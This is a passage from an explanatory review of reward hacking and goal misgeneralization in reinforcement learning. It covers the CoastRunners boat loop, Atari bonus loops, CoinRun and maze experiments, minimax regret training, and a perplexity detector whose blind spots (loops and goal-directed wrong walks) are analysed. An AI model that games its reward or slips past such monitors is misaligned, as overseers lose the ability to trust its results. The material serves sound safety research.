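The expression no longer depends on the route between the two states. If the agent continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and every policy loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, so the same policies are optimal with or without the extra reward. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the first term doesn't vanish, and the agent can gain a little by being near the goal when time runs out.

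Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step along the row loses 1 point, and the final step to the goal earns 100. If the designers add 3 points for each step forwards, a step forwards earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forwards and back then earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this without limit. If the designers instead give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forwards still earns 2 points but a step back loses 4. Going forwards and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designers added anything.

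Potential-based reward shaping also works for tasks with intermediate goals. Ng and colleagues tested it on a grid where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected, so the agent couldn't earn the bonus for the same flag twice.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designers can assume more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that did not have this form.

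Potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the rewards were easier to tune. More importantly, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward even if that reward doesn't capture what the designers want.

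### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

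The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

OpenAI doesn't describe how its researchers noticed the problem. Presumably somebody watched the boat, since the researchers could have detected the problem from the score only if it seemed suspiciously good.

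In the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping. They argue that the points for targets were a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which made going in circles optimal. This explanation is useful but only partly fits OpenAI's description, in which the points appear to be the whole reward rather than an addition to a reward for finishing. If so, making the points potential-based would have removed the loop without giving the agent any reason to finish, so the designers would also have had to reward finishing.

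OpenAI suggested several remedies, including training the agent to imitate human players and having people evaluate its episodes. It thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.

### The endless rally

Experiments by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) show that the timing of feedback matters too. They trained agents without giving them the game's score. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from these choices to predict a reward, and the agent trains on the predicted reward. Normally the comparisons continue throughout training, which corrects the predictor as the agent's behaviour changes.

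In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, a player gains a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An endless rally is worth zero points, which is better than losing, but the agent was meant to win.

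A program made the comparisons in these tests and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so the comparisons were not at fault. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour shifts during training, so a predictor trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. When the comparisons continued throughout training, an agent trained with 3,300 of them matched or nearly matched one trained on the true score.

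This failure was easier to detect than the boat's because the researchers could check the true score, which they had withheld from the agent. They also published videos of the rallies. The method is meant for applications that have no true score, where someone would have to watch the agent to detect a similar failure.

### Atari agents that kept taking the same bonus

An agent can also learn to repeat a loop that leaves it with a poor score. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents to get high scores on 61 Atari games. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until time ran out, and never reached a good score. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

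The time limits allowed an episode to run for up to 100 hours, and otherwise cut it off only if the agent went five minutes without a reward. The five-minute rule stops an agent that is stuck in a corner, but not one that keeps earning rewards in a loop.

The cause of these loops is less clear than in the boat race. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small reward and repeated it for the rest of training. This suggests poor exploration, since better play would have earned more. But the training reward also differed from the game score. As is common in this research, the algorithm treated any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1. In Bowling, this clipping gave the agent a reason to avoid strikes. Ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which was clipped to 1, so the agent earned more by knocking the pins down one by one.

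The bowling agent therefore plays well by the reward it trains on, while the Bank Heist agent may be stuck. The Kangaroo agent could be a mixture of the two. It collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. Toromanoff and colleagues blame poor exploration but suspect that clipping made the problem worse, since it would reduce a large reward for changing level to the size of a small one. Testing an agent that explores better with the same reward would help to separate the causes.

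Some agents ignored the objective by doing nothing. In Tennis, random play loses far more points than it wins, so agents learned not to serve. As with the rally in Pong, a score of zero was better than the other results the agents had experienced.

### What gave the problem away

In all the loops, the agent kept collecting the reward it trained on, so that reward gave no sign of trouble. The boat's score also looked good, and only a human observer could see the problem. The Bank Heist score was poor, but a low score did not single out the looping agents, because most of the other scores were poor too. In half of the games, the better of the two algorithms got no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the human world record.

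An agent can also play well and still get a low score. Toromanoff and colleagues found a bug in the Atari emulator that subtracted a million points whenever a player of the game Asterix reached a million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its score kept dropping to seemingly random values. A ranking based only on score could have placed it below a much weaker agent.

People can spot these failures by watching the agent play, or by looking at a plot of its play, because they know what the game is for. Once someone has noticed the problem, a simple measurement is often enough to detect it again. For example, the fraction of races that the boat finishes would show the problem immediately, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to track this separately while it believed that the score already reflected finishing. A search for unusual behaviour might not have helped either, because a loop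 is highly regular and circling is normal for an agent that always circles.

### What case reports leave open

A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, however many other agents behave as intended. In the boat-racing game, for example, an agent scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

These case reports don't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI describes one game and doesn't report how many others it had trained agents on without such a failure. Christiano and colleagues report only that the rallies occurred "sometimes". Toromanoff and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, with loops in five of 61 Atari games, or about 8%. However, they don't describe a systematic search for loops, so there may have been more. They also trained each algorithm only once on most games.

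Collections of cases also have a selection bias. Krakovna and colleagues gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. A failure enters the list only if someone notices it and finds it interesting enough to write up and submit. A flipped block or a burning boat easily meets these conditions, but a delivery robot that takes 10% too long probably doesn't. The list also omits failures that nobody notices, which may well be the more dangerous ones.

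Krakovna and colleagues write that these behaviours are common and that the list demonstrates the magnitude of the problem. The list is good evidence that specifications can go wrong in many different ways, but it can't show that specification gaming is common, because it doesn't count the agents that did what their designers wanted. The proportions of different failures in the list are also unreliable, since some kinds make better stories than others. Inclusion also depends on judgement. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to separate undesirable solutions, such as the flipped block, from welcome surprises, such as the Go program AlphaGo's famous move 37.

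A survey of a defined body of work avoids much of this selection. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published research on autonomous driving, and found flaws in almost all of it. This suggests that, at least in that field, faulty rewards are much more common than the collected anecdotes could establish. But a flawed reward doesn't always produce bad behaviour, because the agent may never discover how to exploit it.

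Case reports also provide little evidence of what the same agent would do elsewhere. On a course without a lagoon, the boat might race properly because that was the best way to hit targets, or it might drive around looking for another place to circle. It might also have learned only the movements that worked in that lagoon, and fail anywhere else. OpenAI's report fits all three possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in the platform game CoinRun.

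## Controlled experiments that move the goal

Controlled experiments can separate explanations that the boat race leaves open, because the researchers choose the training and test conditions. They train an agent in levels where the intended goal and a simpler proxy require the same behaviour. Then they stop training, place the agent in levels where the two goals require different behaviour, and record which goal it follows. The reward correctly describes the task throughout, so a faulty reward can't explain a failure.

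*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing if at least one is not. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, so training on such mazes alone never penalises an agent for heading to the corner.

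Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn general skills instead of memorising moves, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not at test. Most real tasks probably meet both conditions, but that doesn't guarantee an agent will learn the proxy. To see whether it does, the researchers adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. They usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agents saw only the screen pixels.

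### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level, next to a wall. During testing, they put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

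An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it occasionally, because the coin sometimes lies in its path. These accidental touches could look like partial success, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the visible coin apparently influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, averaging over 10 training runs, and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins.

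When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and increasing that percentage improved them further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. That was enough for their agents to find coins throughout the level, including in the first 80%, where they had never seen one.

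### A wall the agent can pass through

Moving the coin shows that the agent's goal isn't the coin, but it doesn't show what the goal is. The agent might be trying to reach the wall at the end or just to move right. Either goal would make it run to the end of the level, wherever the coin is. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by making the end wall passable.

| Possible goal | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall made passable |
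|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Passes through and keeps going |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. If those cases are independent, the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. This is strong evidence that the wall is not the agent's goal, and it is consistent with the goal being to move right.

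The experiment also showed a conflict within the agent. The training algorithm uses two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward from each situation. During training, the critic's estimates help adjust the actor. The researchers compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

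In a typical episode with the passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked with the agent just left of the wall. The actor kept moving right, past the wall, where the estimate was lower, so it wasn't seeking the states that the critic valued most. This can happen because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates once training is over. Training also hadn't covered what to do after reaching the wall, because the episode had always ended when the agent reached the coin beside it.

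Designers who read only the critic's estimates would therefore have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have mispredicted its behaviour in all 114 cases. The actor's behaviour still has several possible explanations, because "move right", "move away from the start" and "keep going in the same direction" all predict that the agent will pass through the wall. A mirrored level, with the agent starting at the right and the coin at the left, could distinguish the first explanation from the other two if the agent can still play it.

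### The corner, the gem and the line

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, enlarging the region with each agent. As the region grew, the agents found cheese in the rest of the maze more often, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Randomly placing the coin in CoinRun had a much stronger effect. One likely reason is that an agent that heads for the corner first loses little if the cheese is nearby, while running to the end of a CoinRun level is a serious mistake if the coin is near the start.

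In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time, so position was no longer a clue. At test the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward fits both choices equally well. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, the choice counts as misalignment only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

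Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to examine whether such agents prefer colour to shape, and found a more arbitrary cause for their behaviour. They first noticed two flaws in the original comparison. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which made the lines disappear about 50% of the time but the gems only about 20%. The yellow line and the yellow gem also had slightly different shades.

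Researchers redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but some had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The explanation probably lies in how the agents receive colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either grid. On a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, although many had no strong preference. Their preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly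 they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape may thus depend largely on which grid the agent happened to use in training.

In this experiment, an agent on its way to a yellow line accidentally stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated 80% as a full preference. The 89% in the original maze is not directly comparable because it excludes the forced crossings.

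Rare preferences can also appear by chance. In a batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing one agent may therefore be a poor guide to how another agent trained the same way will behave. The preference for colour isn't general, since Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes.

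### When a means becomes the goal

In the Keys and Chests maze, described earlier, the agent hoarded keys that it could not use. Each key can open only one chest. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a typical training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key lets the agent open another chest. A typical test level has 10 keys and 3 chests, so every key after the third is useless. An agent that values keys for their own sake therefore does well in the training levels but wastes time collecting useless keys in the test levels.

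Langosco and colleagues point out that keys are also easier to learn about, because the agent encounters them more often than it earns a reward. Hoarding keys reduces the agent's return only slightly at first. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowers the value of a later chest by about 5%. The loss is larger when the agent runs out of time before opening the remaining chests.

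Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where the agent's own success changed the conditions. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster is destroyed and the shield is used up. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters, and it switched to apples almost as well as one trained on 200-step episodes.

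They also produced an example without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown letters, such as "j + o − 6". In each example, the computer prompts for the value of each letter before giving the answer. The model performed well on sums with one or three unknowns. With none, it tended to output needless questions such as "What's 6?" before the answer, even though the instructions were to answer once all the values were known. In all three cases, the agent or model had learned a useful step towards the goal and kept performing it when it no longer helped.

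### Following a bad guide

The only sign of error that the agents in the coin and cheese experiments received was a lack of reward. The agent that follows a partner through coloured spheres is a harder case, because it can see its own past rewards. Shah and colleagues tested it with one partner that visited the spheres in the right order, one that moved at random, and one that always chose a wrong sphere next. Each world had five spheres and a new layout of obstacles, and the researchers ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. The agent kept following the partner that chose wrong spheres, despite the negative rewards.

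The agent's training helps to explain this. It earned rewards only for its own visits to spheres, not for staying close to its partner, but the partner always visited them in the right order, so following it was an excellent strategy. The partner sometimes disappeared during an episode, which taught the agent to remember the order and continue alone. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. Training never required it to distrust a partner. Its weights were fixed during testing, so a negative reward could affect its behaviour only if it had already learned to respond to one.

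Another team had trained the agent that Shah and colleagues discuss. That team wanted it to learn from others, and suggested training it with a wider range of partners. This case is therefore better evidence of what can happen in ordinary research than the mazes, which researchers designed to produce the failure. Neither kind of experiment shows how often the failure happens.

This agent may not fit their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that it still be capable of the intended task. Here, that includes working out the order without help. They list two capabilities for the agent, moving through the environment and imitating another agent. Its behaviour clearly shows both, but does not clearly show that it can explore to find the right order.

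### Looking inside the agent

A mouse that walks past the cheese may not have noticed it. This is hard to rule out from behaviour alone, but researchers can also examine the network that controls the mouse. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 area of each maze.

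In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor description of this agent. Three distances helped to predict its choice: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese. A statistical model that used these distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the dividing square mattered even when the number of steps was the same, which suggests that the mouse responds to cheese that looks close.

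About halfway through, the network contains 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, the researchers saw high values at the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels matter only because they record where the cheese is, a swap from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such a swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for a swap from a maze with the cheese in a different place.

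They could also steer the mouse directly by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a large positive value, which often sent it past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese had a larger effect, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

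These results show, as the mouse's path alone can't, that the network records where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves. A general failure to see the cheese is therefore unlikely to explain why the mouse sometimes ignores it. In the grid study by Arghal and colleagues, by contrast, altering the internal map didn't change the model's moves. The mouse network's 11 channels don't reveal which goal the mouse will pursue in a particular maze, however. When the swapped values put the cheese far from its old training area, the mouse sometimes ignored it, just as it ignored real cheese there.

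An alternative is to train a policy that people can read from the start. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. Each branching point compares one feature of the situation with a threshold, and each path through the tree ends in an action. The trees have about 50 nodes on average. Many earlier methods train a neural network and then build a tree that imitates it, but the tree may differ from the network it is meant to explain. SYMPOL avoids this mismatch because the tree people read is the policy that controls the agent.

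*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case study in which a SYMPOL agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. The agent consistently solved the training task, but its decision tree showed that it had not learned the actual task. The researchers built test levels that varied the positions of the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they expected from the tree. They then retrained it on randomised levels.

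The tree showed the problem before any test did, while the agent's behaviour in training was perfect. This is an advantage over experiments that depend on someone thinking of the right test. By both Langosco's and Shah's definitions, the failure looks more like a capability failure than the goal misgeneralization the case study describes, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing another goal. The method depends on a tree small enough to read, and a policy that plays from raw pixels may not fit into 50 nodes.

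### Is a wrong goal just a shortcut?

A sceptic could object that "wrong goal" is just another name for a learned shortcut, since networks often rely on features that happened to work in training. In one well-known case, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Shah and colleagues treat this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. The objection seems right in this case, because the classifier gives a single answer to each picture, and saying it has a "goal" adds nothing to saying it uses snow.

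Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from shortcut reward functions, two explanations that can lead to different predictions for agents that act over many steps. A mouse with a shortcut policy might have learned a sequence of moves that usually led to the corner, and it would get lost if the walls changed. A mouse with the corner as its goal would find a new route there, as the mice did in newly generated mazes. The agents-and-devices test compares the same two explanations formally.

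CoinRun is less clear, because "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" could describe a goal or a simple habit, and the 114 passages through the wall fit both. The experiments inside the maze network also support both readings. A single edit could send the mouse to a new place by a suitable route, which a fixed sequence of moves could not explain. But the mouse's tendency to seek cheese that looks close, even when the path is long, resembles a rule of thumb.

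Shortcuts and goals can also occur in the same agent. The agents that preferred the yellow gem to the red line probably recognised their target by a shortcut, the green grid, but they used general navigation skill to reach it in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

The objection is correct that these experiments don't establish anything like a desire. But describing an agent as having the wrong goal is still useful when it predicts that the agent will stay competent in new conditions and misuse that competence. The agent that followed the bad guide behaved as predicted, and as a result did worse than it would have by moving at random.

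### Predicting the goal from the training history

Most of these experiments reveal a proxy only after training. Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. They used 298 agents, many trained on two goal objects in succession. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object with no reward. Brown and Young then built a simple model of how training on one goal affects the value of other objects.

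In a simplified version of the model, each feature has a salience s, which measures how readily the agent learns to value it. Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level and shares the increase among the goal's features in proportion to s². For an agent without earlier training, another object's value relative to the goal is then

(sum of s² over the features it shares with the goal) / (sum of s² over all the goal's features).

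Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, and the agent trains on a red cross. A blue cross then has 0.80 of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 0.20. If the agent next trains on the red ring, only the remaining 0.80 of the full value has to be learned. The ring shape gains 4/5 of that, or 0.64, compared with 0.80 without the earlier training. The value of red rises from 0.20 to 0.36, and the value of the cross shape stays at 0.80.

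The agents showed all three effects. They continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. The full model, which allows training on one feature to affect the value of another, has 57 fitted parameters for all the agents together, although each agent's network has 4.8 million. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

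A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences. The researchers trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories make up for this, but the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that another seed could noticeably change an individual agent's preferences. For this reason, designers can use a prediction from the training history to choose which proxies to test for, but not as a replacement for testing the agent they intend to use.

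### How much variety is enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why a few unusual training levels can't be relied on to prevent the problem, although making 2% of levels random worked in CoinRun. Suppose the best possible return in each level is 1, and an agent that always goes to the corner gets 1 if the cheese is there and 0 if it isn't. If 1% of the training levels have the cheese elsewhere, the agent still averages 0.99. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well stop at this one. In general, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

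They propose to train on the agent's worst levels instead of the average one. An agent's regret in a level is

regret = best possible expected return − the agent's expected return.

An adversary, which is another part of the training program, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. In the example, the mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01, but the adversary can fill its training with mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and its regret on those is 1. This approach is called minimax regret because the agent minimises the maximum regret the adversary can produce.

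If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is at most 0.01 also has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, including the ones it will meet in use. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the proxy is. If the agent sees only part of the level, there may be no policy with zero regret in every level, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

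The researchers compared this approach with ordinary training on random levels in three small maze games. The cheese was usually in the corner in one game and usually on a dish in another, and the third game was Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and also trained with none. Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, but only 1% was needed to prevent this in the dish game. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply to all games.

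The adversaries worked with the same supply of levels but selected those with high estimated regret for repeated training. In the corner game, every version of the method prevented the problem when 1% of the supply was distinguishing. The strongest version also made small changes to the levels it had selected and used the exact best return for each one, supplied by a program. It remained robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

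Designers don't normally know the best possible return, so a more realistic version estimated regret from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. With this estimate, the strongest adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. This happened because levels with many keys contain few chests. The agent rarely gets a high return there by luck, so the estimated regret stays low even when the agent is hoarding keys.

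An adversary can't select a kind of level that never appears. When the supply had no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if it could create them by changing other levels, for example by moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in these rare levels, which designers may never have considered when they wrote it.

High regret on a level means the agent falls far short of what is possible there, so it could help to find misaligned behaviour as well as to prevent it. But a mouse that can't find its way through a difficult maze also has high regret, so someone still has to look at where the mouse went, or change the maze again, to tell whether it was lost or heading for the corner.

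## Detecting unusual action sequences

Unlike tests that move the goal, a statistical detector doesn't require researchers to control the environment or have some idea of what the agent might be pursuing instead. It uses records of normal episodes to estimate how agents usually behave, and scores each new episode by how unusual it is. In July 2025, Shihab and colleagues introduced a detector of this kind for objective misalignment that uses only the order of the agent's actions. They also introduced a detector for each of the other five categories in their taxonomy.

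### How the detector scores an episode

The method comes from language processing, where programs have long predicted the next word from the few words before it. Shihab and colleagues apply it to runs of three actions:

1. The detector counts every run of three consecutive actions in a set of normal episodes.
2. From these counts, it estimates the probability of each action given the previous two. If "left, forward" occurs 100 times and "forward" comes next in 80 of them, the estimate for "forward" is 0.8.
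3. It combines the probabilities of all the actions in a new episode into a single number, the perplexity.
4. It flags the episode if the perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes.

For an episode with N actions, the formula is

PPL = 2^( −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁) ).

The perplexity of an action sequence equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of its actions. If every action has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and the agent's next action is as hard to predict as a coin toss.

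Suppose normal episodes in a maze have a mean perplexity of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold is then 2.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. Three invented episodes show what the detector does with this threshold:

| Episode | Probability of each action | Perplexity | Flagged? | Misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop of common moves | 0.8 | 1.25 | No | Yes |
| New shortcut that works better | 0.25 | 4 | Yes | No |
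| Skilled walk to the wrong corner | About 0.5 | About 2 | No | Yes |

The detector misclassifies all three. It passes the loop because it flags only high perplexity, and a loop of common moves is more predictable than normal behaviour. A second threshold at 2.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4 would flag this loop, but it would also flag an agent that walks efficiently down a long corridor.

The detector doesn't flag the walk to the corner because it uses only actions, without states. The walk consists of the same turns and straight stretches as a walk to the cheese, and the detector has no information about where the corner or the cheese is. Two agents that make the same moves in different mazes get the same perplexity, even if only one ends up at the cheese.

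The shortcut has a high perplexity only because normal agents hadn't found it, and the formula doesn't measure whether an episode went well. Adding more normal episodes might eventually lower the shortcut's perplexity, but it wouldn't help with the other two.

The detector should do better with agents that use actions normal agents rarely use. Shihab and colleagues later tried it on the Tetris agent that pauses to avoid losing, a case their taxonomy lists under specification gaming. It flagged the agent with a confidence of 0.91 because of the many pauses. But under the formula, this result depends on how long normal players stay paused. If they usually stay paused for a while, then a third pause is very likely after two, and an endless pause has a perplexity close to 1.

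### Long episodes, unseen triples and continuous actions

Perplexity averages over the whole episode, so a long episode can hide a short deviation. Suppose ten actions each have probability 0.05 and all the others have probability 0.5. In an episode of 40 actions, the perplexity is about 3.6, and the detector flags it. In an episode of 100 actions, it is about 2.5, which is below the threshold.

A triple that never occurred in the normal episodes has an estimated probability of zero, which makes the perplexity infinite. The usual remedy is to give unseen triples a small probability, but the published formula doesn't include one, and its size can determine whether an episode is flagged. For example, an episode might have 20 actions, of which 19 have a probability of 0.5 and one completes an unseen triple. If that last action is given a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 2.4 and the episode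 passes, but at 0.001 the perplexity is 2.7 and the detector flags it.

Counting triples also requires a limited list of actions. An Atari joystick allows at most 18, which makes 5,832 possible triples. But the study also covers robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, where an action is a set of continuous forces on the joints, so the same triple practically never occurs twice. Designers could sort each force into low, medium or high. HalfCheetah, a running robot with six motors, would then have 729 possible actions and about 387 million possible triples, so nearly every triple in a new episode could still be new. The July 2025 text mentions measures of movement smoothness for such tasks, but the perplexity formula does not include them.

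### The 2025 study

Shihab and colleagues tested their six detectors in 15 environments: five Atari games, four MuJoCo tasks, three grid worlds and three environments of their own. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination of environment and algorithm, and collected 15,247 episodes, or about 20 for each of the 750 training runs. Hacking mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800 of training, so the data must be a small sample of what the agents did.

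Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes. On these, the objective-misalignment detector had a precision of 0.776, a recall of 0.812 and an AUROC of 0.798. The researchers also compared the ensemble of all six detectors with general-purpose methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six detectors | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| Without the objective-misalignment detector | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
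| LSTM autoencoder | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| Isolation forest | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.672 | 0.689 |
| One-class SVM | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.653 | 0.671 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.600 | 0.634 |

The LSTM autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal episodes, and it flags any episode it reconstructs badly. An isolation forest flags episodes that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal episodes. The random forest, unlike the others, learns directly from the experts' labels.

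The ensemble clearly outperforms these methods, but part of its lead probably comes from two detectors that compare the proxy reward with the true reward. Those detectors cover specification gaming and proxy optimization, which together make up 71% of the labelled hacking. Designers who can compute the true reward may not need an elaborate detector to see that an agent is neglecting it.

Removing the objective-misalignment detector lowers the ensemble's F1 and recall by only 0.013 each. The drop in recall corresponds to about six of the labelled hacking episodes. The detector catches about 70 misaligned episodes when used alone, so the other five detectors must also catch nearly all of them. Shihab and colleagues conclude that no detector is redundant, but the drop in F1 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02 that they later reported for these scores.

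Expert labels for the other 13,091 episodes would have been too expensive, so Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. This labelling is circular because it assumes that the detectors are right when enough of them agree, so it can't measure how often they are right. An episode that only the action-sequence detector flagged would count as normal, even if the agent was misaligned. The researchers acknowledge the problem and use these episodes only to explore patterns, not to evaluate the detectors.

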